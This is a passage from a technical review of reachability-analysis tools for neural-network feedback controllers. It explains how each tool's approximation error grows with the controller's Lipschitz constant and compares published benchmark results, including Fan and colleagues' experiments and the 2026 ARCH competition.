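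Adding terms to the Taylor series helps only if ar is small. The function tanh has singularities in the complex plane at a distance of π/2 from zero, so its series about zero converges only for ar below π/2, or about 1.57. At ar = 0.5, the polynomials of degree 1, 3 and 5 have errors of 0.038, 0.0038 and 0.0004. At ar = 5, the errors are 4, 38 and 379. A series about another point converges over a wider range because that point is farther from the singularities. If the neuron's input is centred on 3, the limit rises to 3.4.

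Some tools avoid the divergence by fitting a polynomial to the neuron in another way. The best polynomial of each degree converges to tanh over any range, but more slowly as ar grows. Reducing the error tenfold takes about one extra degree at ar = 0.5, seven at ar = 5 and 73 at ar = 50. A general polynomial of degree 7 in four state variables has 330 terms, and one of degree 73 has more than 1.3 million. In practice tools use low degrees and accept the error, or split the set to reduce r.

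ReLU neurons behave differently because they are linear except at one kink. If the neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout the current set, a tool can model max(0, ax) without error, however large the slope a is. If x ranges from −r to r, the best straight line has an error of ar/4. This error grows in proportion to a without limit, because a ReLU neuron does not saturate. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022), which describes the method behind CORA, gives a closed-form quadratic approximation for this case. When the range is centred on the kink, the quadratic's error interval is half as wide as the line's.

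### How later layers multiply the error

In a network with several layers, each layer passes on the error from the layers before it and adds its own. Let ρₖ be the list of error half-widths for the neurons in layer k. If the tool stores each error as an interval, multiplying by the weight matrix W turns the half-widths into |W|ρ, where |W| is the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Each neuron then scales its error by at most its steepest slope over the current range. With these slopes on the diagonal of a matrix Sₖ and the neurons' own misfits in eₖ,

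ρₖ = Sₖ|Wₖ|ρₖ₋₁ + eₖ.

For a network with two hidden layers and a linear output layer, an uncertainty s in the state reaches the output as

|W₃| S₂ |W₂| S₁ |W₁| s.

At the output, the misfits of the first hidden layer become |W₃|S₂|W₂|e₁, and those of the second become |W₃|e₂. The matrix product in front of s bounds how far the output can move when each state variable moves by a given amount, so it is a coordinate-by-coordinate Lipschitz bound. It is never larger than the product of the layer norms when those norms measure the largest change in any coordinate. It can still be far larger than the true constant, because taking absolute values removes all cancellation between positive and negative weights.

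The small network with h₁ = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂) and output h₁ + 2h₂ shows the loss. Near the state (1, 2) both neurons are active, so the network is exactly the linear function 2x₁ + x₂. If each state variable has an error of ±s, the output can be off by at most 3s. The interval calculation gives h₁ an error of 5s and h₂ an error of 2s, and combines them to 5s + 2·2s = 9s, which is three times too large even though the tool has modelled both neurons perfectly.

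More neurons can make the gap wider. In the staircase controller with 100 ReLU neurons of alternating sign, 11 neurons are active for x between 0.102 and 0.108, and the true slope is 1. The interval calculation adds all 11 contributions, so it multiplies the incoming error by 11. If all 100 neurons were active, it would multiply the error by 100, which equals the product of the layer norms.

The closed loop then repeats the multiplication at every control step. In the scalar loop with u = −5x, interval remainders grow by a factor of 1.631 per step if the tool applies the controller's true slope of 5. If the controller is a network whose absolute weight product is 20, the factor is 1.105 + 0.105·20, or about 3.2 per step.

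### Verisig and the Taylor-model tools

Verisig reuses the plant's integrator to analyse the network. The function tanh solves a simple differential equation: if y(0) = 0 and

y′ = v(1 − y²),

then y(1) = tanh(v). Verisig treats the neuron's input v as a constant, adds y to the system as an extra state variable, and lets Flow* integrate for one unit of artificial time. A sigmoid neuron has a similar equation. Because the network's layers run one after another between two stretches of plant motion, the result is a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between sets of differential equations. Schilling and colleagues note that this preserves the dependencies in the Taylor model but excludes ReLU networks, whose kinks have no such equation. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute Verisig's long run times to the number of variables, since every neuron adds one.

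A steep network produces large neuron inputs v, which make y change quickly at the start of the unit of artificial time, so the integrator needs shorter steps to keep its remainder small. The integration also has the same kind of sign problem as the plant x′ = −x. A small error in y shrinks by a factor of cosh²(v) during the integration, but if the integrator tracks the error only as an interval and bounds its rate of change by the absolute value, the computed error bound grows by that factor instead. The factor is 1.27 for v = 0.5 and about 5,500 for v = 5.

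Verisig 2.0 drops the automaton and passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, it replaces each neuron with a second-order Taylor series around the middle of the neuron's input range, so the single-neuron calculation applies almost directly. When the range is centred on zero, the quadratic term vanishes and the polynomial is the tangent line.

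POLAR also works layer by layer, but fits a Bernstein polynomial to each neuron. Since each polynomial has only one variable, the neuron's input, POLAR avoids ReachNN's grid over all the state variables. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster version that processes the neurons of a layer in parallel and handles ReLU more precisely. It accepts any feedforward network with continuous activation functions.

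POLAR limits the growth of remainders by storing them symbolically. Suppose an error interval I passes through two linear maps, A and then B. Ordinary interval arithmetic computes the box |A|I and then |B||A|I. POLAR instead keeps I unchanged, records the product BA, and computes |BA|I only when it needs a number. Positive and negative terms can then cancel inside BA before POLAR takes absolute values. For the two-neuron network near (1, 2), this gives the correct 3s instead of 9s.

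The same technique reduces the wrapping effect in the plant's integrator. After eight rotations by 45 degrees, the product of the rotation matrices is the identity, so the stored interval returns to its original size instead of growing sixteenfold. Dutta and colleagues used this Flow* option with a queue of 200 symbolic remainders, equal to the number of integration steps in the 20-second TORA run.

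Symbolic storage handles only the linear part of each map. The misfit of a neuron's polynomial still enters as a new interval, and so do products of remainders with other terms. A network steep enough to give every neuron a large misfit therefore adds large new intervals even if none of the old errors grows. If the tool starts a new record for the control input at each step, it also loses the link between errors in the state and errors in the input. In the scalar loop, a remainder that kept its symbol through both network and plant would shrink to 0.579 of its size at each step.

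### CORA's polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. In two dimensions, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Multiplying a zonotope by a weight matrix multiplies every generator by that matrix. The weights keep their signs, so terms of opposite sign can still cancel, whereas interval remainders lose this cancellation.

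CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also multiply factors together. For example, the points (α, α² + 0.1β), with α and β between −1 and 1, form a slightly thickened parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can match. Factors such as α, which may appear in several terms, describe the shape of the set, while factors such as β appear in one term each and represent the errors.

For each neuron, CORA bounds the input range, fits a quadratic or a straight line, and adds an error interval. Kochdumper and colleagues fit the quadratic by regression on ten samples, which they found usually more accurate than a Taylor series for sigmoid and tanh neurons. To bound the difference between the neuron and the quadratic, they sample it closely enough that it can change by at most 0.001 between neighbouring samples. They choose the spacing using the maximum slopes of tanh and the sigmoid, which are 1 and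 0.25.

CORA thus relies on a Lipschitz constant, but only that of the activation function. A steeper network still requires more samples because it widens the neuron's input range. If the difference has slope at most 1, a range of width 10 needs about 10,000 samples, and a network ten times as steep needs ten times as many. In ReachNN's grid, the same change multiplies the number of samples by 10,000 if there are four state variables.

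Each layer of quadratics doubles the degree of the polynomial. With four factors, the polynomial can have up to 14 different terms after one layer (degree 2), 69 after two (degree 4) and 494 after three (degree 8). CORA can limit the number of terms by moving small ones into the error part or by using straight lines in the later layers, but either choice makes the set less precise.

The tool then combines the states and control inputs into one set for the plant analysis. Kochdumper and colleagues' formula keeps the factors they share, so the combined set preserves the link between each state and its input. The formula also aligns the first-order effects of the error factors. So in the scalar loop, both the main part of the set and the errors inherited from earlier steps shrink by a factor of 0.579, as long as CORA does not have to simplify the set in between.

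Kochdumper and colleagues compared image sets on randomly generated networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 hidden neurons. Polynomial zonotopes enclosed the outputs more tightly than zonotopes, star sets or Taylor models. The researchers attribute the advantage over Taylor models to zonotopic remainders, which grow more slowly, and to regression quadratics, which fit better.

They also report that CORA was faster than its competitors on all but two of their closed-loop benchmarks. For an adaptive cruise controller with tanh neurons, they list 2 seconds for CORA, 312 for POLAR and 1,512 for Verisig 2.0. The other tools' times come from earlier publications, so they were measured on different computers. On one tanh benchmark with two state variables, POLAR succeeded in 3 seconds and CORA failed, so neither representation is always more precise. Wang and colleagues later ran their own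 tests and ranked POLAR-Express ahead of CORA and five other tools, so in both papers the tool being introduced came first.

Wang and colleagues also class CORA as a tool that computes only the range of the reachable set, and POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 as tools that compute a function. The two groups use different tests, so this doesn't contradict what Kochdumper and colleagues say about dependencies. A Taylor model in POLAR-Express expresses the current state as a function of the initial state and time. A polynomial zonotope doesn't have those variables, but it can still link the current state to the current control input, which is the link that prevents dependency loss within a control step.

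### JuliaReach's conversions

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between them at every control step. Schilling and colleagues keep the linear part of the Taylor model exactly, as generators, and enclose the nonlinear part and the remainder in a box. They then pass the zonotope through the network, using the zonotope rule to choose one straight line per neuron. Finally, they reduce the output zonotope to a form that converts back to a Taylor model without loss.

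The method preserves the relations among the state variables because the tool replaces only the control inputs and leaves the states' Taylor model unchanged. In the published algorithm, however, the new inputs get their own variables, which reintroduces dependency loss. With a single control input, the zonotope is an interval, and the scalar loop's reachable set again grows by 1.631 per step.

JuliaReach therefore depends on L in two ways. A steep network makes the linear approximations of the neurons fit worse, and even with a perfect fit, the width of the control range would still carry over into the state at the next step. Splitting the initial set helps with both but requires more runs. Schilling and colleagues found the zonotope results relatively coarse for the TORA controller and had to split the initial set heavily. JuliaReach took 2,040 seconds on that benchmark, compared with 30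 for Sherlock, but was as fast or faster on the other benchmarks in the comparison.

### Star sets and linear bounds

NNV represents sets as star sets. A star set also combines a centre with generators, but its factors must satisfy a list of linear inequalities instead of staying between −1 and 1. These inequalities allow NNV to cut a set along a plane. When the current set contains a ReLU neuron's kink, NNV can cut it into an active and an inactive part and analyse each exactly. A network with v neurons can produce up to 2ᵛ parts.

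The number of cuts depends on where the kinks are, so multiplying the output layer's weights by ten makes the controller ten times as steep without adding any cuts. In this sense the exact method is insensitive to L. But it has to merge the parts to keep their number manageable over many control steps, and Kochdumper and colleagues note that merging often causes a large over-approximation.

The alternative is to skip the cut and enclose the kink in a triangle, whose sides are the two branches of the ReLU function and the line joining their ends. For an input range from −w to w, the triangle has half the area of the parallelogram from the zonotope rule. Both areas grow with w, so a steep earlier layer loosens both enclosures by widening the input range. NNV then loses dependencies when it passes the control set to a separate plant analysis, as it did on the unicycle.

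CROWN instead encloses each neuron between two straight lines, which need not be parallel, and combines them into two linear functions of the state that bound the whole network from below and above. For each neuron, it chooses the upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight that follows, so it keeps the signs from layer to layer, as zonotopes do. A large ar still forces the two lines apart. For a tanh neuron with a range centred on zero, no pair of parallel lines can do better than the last column of the single-neuron table.

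How a tool uses these linear functions matters as much as how tight they are. As a simple baseline, Wang and colleagues took only the output range from the CROWN-based verifier α,β-CROWN and passed it to Flow* as an interval. CROWN-Reach instead passes on the linear functions themselves. According to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, it combines them symbolically with the plant's Taylor models and splits the initial set into many boxes that it processes in parallel. In the scalar loop, the same analysis of the network would give a factor of 1.631 with the baseline and 0.579 with CROWN-Reach.

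The tool immrax also uses CROWN's bounds, but it follows the edges of a single box or polytope through time instead of building a series of Taylor models. One of its two algorithms uses lower and upper bounds with the same slope and linearises the plant around a central trajectory, which lets the network's feedback cancel growth in the plant. Because immrax assumes that the network updates its output continuously, it analyses a slightly different system from the sampled one, which can change the result. In the 2026 competition, the other three tools verified a pendulum controller that samples every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found that the same controller misses its target under continuous feedback.

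### Sherlock measures the misfit

Sherlock, the tool by Dutta and colleagues, fits one polynomial to the whole network instead of one to each neuron. It then computes how far the ReLU network and the polynomial actually differ:

1. Sample the network over the current set and fit a linear function by regression. If the error is too large, fit quadratic terms to what remains, and so on.
2. Replace the polynomial by linear pieces that stay within a chosen tolerance of it.
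3. Find the largest and smallest difference between the network and the linear pieces.
4. Add the tolerance to get the controller error.

The third instruction is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron has a 0-or-1 variable that records whether it is active, and other variables record which linear piece applies. The solver finds the largest difference over all combinations, so the result covers every state in the set, not only the sampled ones. The program contains no Lipschitz constant and no product of weight matrices.

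The nearly linear polynomial for the TORA controller has slopes with magnitudes up to 2.1, while all its quadratic coefficients are below 0.001. Its error of ±0.018 must therefore come mostly from kinks and small bends that a quadratic can't fit.

Adding two ReLU neurons can make any controller of this kind much steeper without affecting the error. Since max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, two neurons with large output weights can add the term −100x to the controller. L can rise by about 100, but the regression absorbs the new term into the polynomial, so the misfit stays the same. The sampling term in ReachNN's error bound would grow in proportion to L. Tools that model each neuron separately would also do badly if the set contains x = 0, because both neurons then have their kinks inside the set. For a set from −r to r, their combined error is ±50r, half the range of the added term. The kinks cancel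 exactly in the sum, but bounding the neurons one by one misses this cancellation.

For Sherlock, a steep region therefore adds almost no error unless curvature or kinks change the slope inside the current set. The benchmarks from Dutta and colleagues, who used quadratics throughout, give some support for this. The largest error ranged from 0.000068 for a network with 156 neurons to 0.66 for one with 56. The initial box was 0.1 wide in each variable for the first network and 0.4 wide for the second. But the networks also control different plants, and L is not reported, so the comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of steepness.

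A large L still tends to make Sherlock's task harder, because controllers have limited outputs. If the output must stay between −1 and 1, its slope can stay at 100 over a distance of at most 0.02. A set wider than that in the steep direction must contain a bend. The steeper car controller could maintain a slope equal to its Lipschitz bound over less than a tenth of the initial box's width. The bound on L doesn't determine whether the current set contains the bend, because that depends on the trajectory.

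The mixed-integer programs that measure the misfit took 80% of the 37-second TORA run and 93% of a 57-second run for a network with 500 neurons in two layers. Kinks add to this time because the solver has to consider both cases for any neuron that switches between active and inactive within the set. The method also needs a separate polynomial for each control input.

### The tools in 2026

In the 2026 ARCH competition, the most recent comparison, developers ran CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 shared benchmarks, using the same hardware. The controllers are still small, with fewer than a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers. CORA verified or falsified 21 of its 23 instances and CROWN-Reach 21 of 22, often within ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report almost the same set of solved instances as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become two to four times faster on several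 of them.

The competition report gives no Lipschitz constants. Its closest comparison of controllers with different steepness is a navigation task, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The task has two controllers with the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. The developers trained one by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states, to make it robust to small changes in its input.

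| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 boxes | 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result listed | 33 s, 225 boxes |

None of these tools computes L, but the robust controller was much easier to verify for all three tools that have results on both controllers. Training on sets penalises large changes in the output, so the robust controller probably has smaller slopes in the region that matters. But the training may also have changed the robot's path or its distance from the obstacle, so the table doesn't show that smaller slopes were the reason.

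Results for TORA with the ReLU controller suggest that verification takes more boxes and more time when a tool drops the link between state and control input. JuliaReach, which drops the link, split the initial set into 240 boxes and took 66 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which keeps it, needed 12 boxes and 3 seconds. The number of boxes is a better comparison than the time because the tools also differ in other respects, including how they run boxes in parallel. JuliaReach verified TORA with the sigmoid and tanh controllers without any splitting, but those instances start from much smaller sets.

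On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and used 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach proved the property only for an initial set a hundred times narrower in each uncertain variable.

Two benchmarks remain especially hard. In the first, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from another spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, but that can't be the whole explanation. CORA's reachable set exploded while the simulated trajectories appeared stable, and the size of the set doesn't depend on the property being checked. The plant is linear, so most of the excess probably came from the network, which has 512 tanh neurons, or from the repeated exchange between network and plant. The initial set is also large, at 36 metres across in each position. JuliaReach succeeded after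 halving the range of initial velocities.

The other hard benchmark is a pole on a cart. Its controller samples every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to analyse the network 500 times over the ten-second horizon. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that sampling this often makes the reachable sets more conservative, which agrees with the scalar loop, where dependency loss also grows under frequent sampling. CORA verified the property after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in every dimension.

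### How the tools compare

The table shows how each tool models the controller and where the controller's steepness affects the analysis. "First order" means that the tool keeps the linear part of the relation between state and control input and treats the rest as error.

| Tool | Controller model | Main source of error | Dependence on L | State–control dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig | Differential equation for each smooth neuron | Integration with many extra variables | Large neuron inputs need shorter integration steps | Kept in the polynomial |
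| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor series for each neuron | Series remainders, which later layers multiply | Strong, through ar and the absolute weight product | Kept in the polynomial |
| POLAR, POLAR-Express | Polynomial for each neuron, symbolic remainders | Misfit of each neuron | Through ar, with signs preserved between layers | Kept in the polynomial |
| CORA | Quadratic or line for each neuron, polynomial zonotope | Misfit of each neuron, simplification of the set | Through ar, with signs preserved between layers | Kept, including errors to first order |
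| JuliaReach | Line for each neuron, zonotope | Misfit of each neuron, conversion between sets | Through ar, and again through dependency loss | Dropped, though relations among states remain |
| NNV | Star sets, exact or with triangles | Triangles or merging, exchange with the plant analysis | Small in the exact network analysis, large through dependency loss | Mostly lost |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear lower and upper bounds on the network | Gap between the bounds | Through ar, with signs preserved between layers | Kept to first order |
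| immrax | Linear lower and upper bounds on the network | Gap between the bounds, enclosure in a box or polytope | Through ar, with signs preserved between layers | Kept to first order |
| Sherlock | One polynomial for the whole ReLU network | Actual misfit plus a chosen tolerance | None where the network is linear, otherwise through kinks and bends | Kept in the polynomial |

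## What happened when networks with different Lipschitz constants were verified?

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of the Lipschitz constant most directly, in the paper in which they steered the simulated car. They trained nine networks for a simpler plant, with Lipschitz constants between 8.3 and 400, and gave three each to ReachNN, Verisig and Sherlock. ReachNN and Verisig did worse as the constant grew, while Sherlock proved the property every time.

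### Nine networks for one plant

The plant is x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = ux₂² − x₁, the system on which Huang and colleagues compared interval and polynomial enclosures. Trajectories start with x₁ between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.6, and must reach a target box where x₁ is between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ is between 0.05 and 0.3. All nine networks imitate the same optimal controller, but each tool received networks with a different type of activation function.

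| Tool | Activation | L | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | ReLU and tanh | 9.34 | Proved at step 30 | 1,063 s |
| ReachNN | ReLU and tanh | 100 | Unknown at step 30 | 6,668 s |
| ReachNN | ReLU and tanh | 390 | Unknown at step 5 | 13 hours |
| Verisig | tanh | 11.3 | Unknown at step 22 | 11.5 s |
| Verisig | tanh | 100 | Unknown at step 14 | 11.2 s |
| Verisig | tanh | 400 | Unknown at step 5 | 3.0 s |
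| Sherlock | ReLU | 8.3 | Proved at step 30 | 6.0 s |
| Sherlock | ReLU | 50 | Proved at step 30 | 6.0 s |
| Sherlock | ReLU | 93.6 | Proved at step 30 | 6.0 s |

The "unknown" results cover different kinds of failure. Fan and colleagues say that the ReachNN run at L = 390 ended because computation took too long, and that the Verisig run at L = 400 ended because the approximation error was uncontrollable. At L = 100, ReachNN completed all 30 steps but could not show that the system had reached the target.

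ReachNN's average time per step was about 35 seconds at L = 9.34, 220 seconds at L = 100 and 9,400 seconds at L = 390. With two state variables, the number of samples it needs grows as L² if the box and the precision stay the same. That would mean 115 times as many samples at L = 100 as at L = 9.34, and 1,740 times as many at L = 390. The time per step rose less, by factors of about 6 and 260. This may be because part of each step does not depend on sampling, the local Lipschitz bounds differed less than the constants in the table, or the steeper networks ran at a coarser precision. Fan and colleagues do not list the precision, so it is unclear how much a coarser setting contributed to the failure at L = 100.

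From the first network to the last, L rose by a factor of 35, and the number of steps Verisig completed fell from 22 to 5. If the remainder starts at about the same width each time and Verisig stops when the remainder reaches a fixed larger width, the remainder's exponential growth rate rose by a factor of only 4.4. On these assumptions, Verisig's error depends on L, but much less than proportionally.

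### What Fan and colleagues concluded

Fan and colleagues conclude that the way a tool constructs its over-approximation causes most of the blowup, but their wording appears to contain a misprint. As printed, the blowup under ReachNN and Verisig "should be attributed to the change in the controller" and "is in fact primarily caused by the construction of the overapproximation". They almost certainly meant "should not be attributed", because the two claims otherwise contradict each other and "in fact" makes sense only after a denial. The preceding sentence also supports this reading, since it contrasts the two tools with Sherlock, whose sets did not grow significantly.

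A valid flowpipe contains every state the system can reach, so if Sherlock's flowpipe stays narrow, the true reachable set does too. The network with L = 93.6 therefore can't be that steep across the whole initial set. If it were, its output would vary by about 9.4 over a distance of 0.1. The control input is multiplied by x₂², which is about 0.3 at the start, so x₂ would spread by more than 0.5 in a single control step of 0.2 seconds. Either 93.6 overstates the network's slope, or the trajectories miss the steep regions or cross them only briefly.

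For these three networks, then, a larger L did not produce a much larger true set. The conclusion about ReachNN and Verisig relies on an analogy. Their networks imitate the same controller, so their true sets probably stay narrow too, in which case the growth in their flowpipes must come from the tools.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Fan and colleagues report no network that they analysed with two tools. ReachNN accepts all three kinds of network, so they could also have used it on the networks they analysed with Sherlock. Without that comparison, any difference in results between Sherlock and the other tools could also be due to the difference between ReLU and tanh networks.

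On another two-variable plant, Huang and colleagues measured polynomial errors of around 10⁻¹² for a ReLU network and 10⁻⁴ for sigmoid and tanh networks, which suggests that the activation type matters. In the benchmark runs on that plant, the polynomial for the ReLU network had degree 1 in each variable, while the other two had degree 3. An error of 10⁻¹² is probably just rounding, so the ReLU network was almost certainly linear across the sampled box.

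A linear network with any slope would leave an error this small, so L alone does not determine how well a polynomial fits. The fit depends on the network's kinks and curvature inside the current set. Sherlock's three ReLU networks may also have been nearly linear along the trajectories, which would have made them easy to enclose even with a large L.

Another limitation is that Sherlock's networks had Lipschitz constants no higher than 93.6, so there is no Sherlock result to compare with the failures at 390 and 400. The closest comparison is at L ≈ 100, where Sherlock proved the property, ReachNN finished without a proof and Verisig stopped at step 14. Verisig failed earlier as L increased, but none of its three runs produced a proof, even at L = 11.3, so we don't know from them what constant would be low enough.

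The constants are upper bounds, computed as products of layer norms. Schilling and colleagues remark that the Lipschitz estimates in ReachNN tend to be conservative, and the training task gives another reason to doubt that the true slopes differed as much as the bounds. If two networks both stay within 0.05 of the optimal controller, the changes in their outputs between any two states can differ by at most 0.2. Over a distance of 0.1, the width of the initial set, their average slopes can therefore differ by at most 2.

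The nine networks' Lipschitz bounds could still differ by hundreds. Large weights might cancel each other out, the steep stretches might be much shorter than 0.1, or the steepness might lie outside the region where the networks imitate the controller well. Fan and colleagues do not report how closely the networks match the controller. If the match was good, the experiment varied the size of the weights much more than the controller's overall steepness across the initial set.

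This possibility makes the conclusion about the tools more plausible, because controllers with similar outputs should have similar true reachable sets. But the experiment would then provide less evidence about controllers that really are steep. Verisig's results are consistent with this possibility, because large weights can enlarge its errors even if their effects cancel in the final output. The product of layer norms may therefore predict Verisig's difficulties better than the true Lipschitz constant would.

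Each tool also verified only one network at each value of L, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference between two runs came from the particular weights that training produced.

### One network under several tools

Later work compares different tools on one network, which the nine runs did not do. The network, from the benchmarks of Huang and colleagues, controls the same plant and has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons. Verisig returned "Unknown" for it at step 22, where it also failed on the network with L = 11.3. The two may be the same network, but the match could be a coincidence, because Verisig also stopped at step 22 on a sigmoid network for this plant.

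*Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) proved that the system with this network reaches the target. The proof took 38 seconds. In their tests, the original Verisig crashed on the network, and the second version of ReachNN returned "Unknown". Verisig 2.0 limits the growth of remainders in two ways. At each layer, it rotates the Taylor model to line up with the coordinate axes, which reduces the wrapping effect. When the remainder exceeds 1% of the model's total range, the tool replaces the model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder, so it can again track the whole set symbolically.

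Wang and colleagues later ran seven tools on the benchmark, all on one computer. One of them, RINO, encloses trajectories with Taylor series in time whose coefficients are intervals. The table gives the tools' results for the tanh network.

| Tool | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | Proved | 1.6 s |
| RINO | Proved | 1.9 s |
| CORA | Proved | 3.2 s |
| JuliaReach | Proved | 17.2 s |
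| Verisig 2.0 | Proved | 62.1 s |
| NNV | Unknown | 18.6 s |
| Output range from α,β-CROWN, passed to Flow* | Unknown | 299.3 s |

If any of these proofs is correct, the true reachable set fits inside the target, and every "Unknown" for this network is due to over-approximation. The same plant has three other benchmark networks, with ReLU, sigmoid, and mixed ReLU and tanh units. POLAR-Express, JuliaReach and CORA proved the property for all of them, while the range-based baseline proved it for none.

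This is stronger evidence for Fan and colleagues' explanation than their own comparison across tools, because neither the controller nor the activation type changes. However, none of these papers gives the networks' Lipschitz constants, and no one appears to have run the newer tools on the networks with L = 100, 390 or 400. Ivanov and colleagues leave the influence of weight magnitude on verification to future work. They also warn that remainder growth can be misleading on its own, because it also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable set.

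### Six networks for the car

Fan and colleagues ran a second series of experiments on the car in the corridor. For each tool, they trained one network and then retrained it to produce versions with lower Lipschitz constants. The networks for ReachNN have two hidden layers of 20 neurons, with ReLU in the hidden layers and a tanh output. Those for Verisig use tanh throughout.

| Tool | L | Result | Time |
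|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | 13.1 | Proved at step 40 | 4,657 s |
| ReachNN | 100 | Unknown at step 34 | 13,765 s |
| ReachNN | 244.3 | Unknown at step 15 | 13 hours |
| Verisig | 17.1 | Unknown at step 18 | 12 s |
| Verisig | 150.4 | Unknown at step 14 | 12 s |
| Verisig | 348.6 | Unknown at step 6 | 15 s |

The results resemble those for the two-variable plant. Retraining the network to L = 100 let ReachNN continue for 19 more steps, but the computed set still hit a wall before it reached the target. ReachNN verified only the network with L = 13.1. Verisig again failed on every network, and it failed earlier when the constant was larger.

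Differences in architecture or activation type cannot explain the outcome within the ReachNN series, but the controllers do behave differently. The gentlest one takes the car closer to the obstacle, which leaves the verifier less room for error there, yet the proof succeeded. A larger safety margin therefore can't be the reason for the success, although the slower turn may have changed how the true reachable set spreads.

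Verisig's flowpipes for the car still looked tight when the tool stopped, but Fan and colleagues monitored its execution and found that the remainder would have exploded in the next control step. In the scalar recursion with a squared error term, the error also stays small and then grows suddenly.

Fan and colleagues suggest that a larger Lipschitz constant activates more neurons and so gives Verisig a larger hybrid automaton to analyse. This is unlikely, because tanh neurons do not switch between active and inactive states. Verisig also adds one variable per neuron regardless of the weights, so networks with the same architecture should produce automata of the same size. A more likely cause is that larger weights push the neurons' inputs further from zero, which makes the neurons' differential equations harder to enclose.

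### A pendulum on a cart

Huang and colleagues had already compared two controllers for a pendulum on a cart, with Lipschitz bounds of 874.5 and 14.7. The plant has four state variables, and the initial set is 0.05 wide in each. The task was to stabilise the pendulum upright and to verify that the cart's position lies between 2 and 4 after 25 control steps. (The printed equations take the sine of the variable that the text calls the cart's position, so the paper may have swapped the labels for position and angle.)

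For the first network, ReachNN's error bound grew rapidly and was too large to be useful by step 10. Huang and colleagues then trained a second network on samples of the first one's inputs and outputs, with a penalty on the Lipschitz bound. Only the first network's flowpipe blew up, and the polynomial degree cannot be the reason because both runs used Bernstein polynomials of the same degree.

The sampling term in ReachNN's error bound could account for this difference by itself. With about a million samples per control step, a grid over the initial set has 31 cells per side. The sampling term is then 2.8 for L = 874.5 and 0.05 for L = 14.7, even if the polynomial matches the network perfectly. ReachNN would need about 12 million times as many samples for the network with L = 874.5 to reach the same precision as for the other. These figures assume that the local Lipschitz bounds were as large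 as the global ones, which may overstate the difference.

Huang and colleagues suggest a second cause, that Bernstein polynomials can approximate a network more closely when its Lipschitz constant is small. They do not report the misfit and the sampling term separately for this plant, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The two networks also differ in architecture. The first has five layers with 100, 1, 2, 1 and 2 neurons, while the second has three layers of 50 neurons each. In the first network, all the information the controller uses about the state passes through the single neuron in the second layer. A product bound usually becomes looser with depth, but this bottleneck limits the effect because multiplying the norms of the weights into and out of a single active neuron adds no looseness. The bound of 874.5 may therefore be less loose than the five layers suggest. Because the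 networks differ in depth, width and Lipschitz bound, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of L.

When Fan and colleagues presented the second version of ReachNN in 2020, they added several comparisons of networks before and after retraining to lower the constant:

- On the plant from the nine runs, with an added avoid set, the tool returned "Unknown" after 12,718 seconds for the original controller. For the retrained one, it proved the property in 103 seconds.
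- For the benchmark tanh network on the same plant, retraining turned "Unknown" into a proof, but the running time fell only from 76 to 70 seconds.
- For a ReLU network controlling TORA, the tool had already found a proof, and retraining reduced the time from 1,126 to 12 seconds.

A lower Lipschitz constant was associated with a successful proof in some cases and a faster one in others. Fan and colleagues do not give the constants before and after retraining, so these pairs do not show how strongly the result depends on L. In the first comparison, they also allowed a regression error of 0.4 between the old and new controllers, which is enough for the two to control the plant quite differently.

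### Later experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only the controller's Lipschitz constant and measured the effect on flowpipes from newer tools. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) describes a related problem in training a controller by adjusting its parameters and observing how the reachable set computed by ReachNN changes. In an adaptive cruise control task that needs a fairly steep controller, the over-approximation can be so large that these adjustments have no visible effect, and training may fail.

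Recent research mostly tries to reduce over-approximation directly. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes several methods that include information about computed sets in the training loss. One example, *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), penalises the volume of the reachable sets the verifier computes. Without this penalty, sampled trajectories often stay in a region around the goal, but the bounds are too loose to prove that all trajectories do. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains controllers on whole sets of inputs, which makes formal verification possible for large perturbations. Such training may reduce the controller's slope, but these experiments do not separate that effect from other changes in the network.

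*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) measures how much a verifier overestimates the outputs of different policies that choose a robot's actions from camera images. For each policy, it divides the width of the computed output set by the largest deviation that an adversarial attack found within the same input set. Under the same verifier, the median ratio was 16.38 after set-based training and above 500 for the three comparison policies, so training can change the ratio by a factor of more than 30. Part of each ratio may reflect attacks that missed the worst case, and the measurement covers only the policy's output, not the reachable sets of the closed loop.

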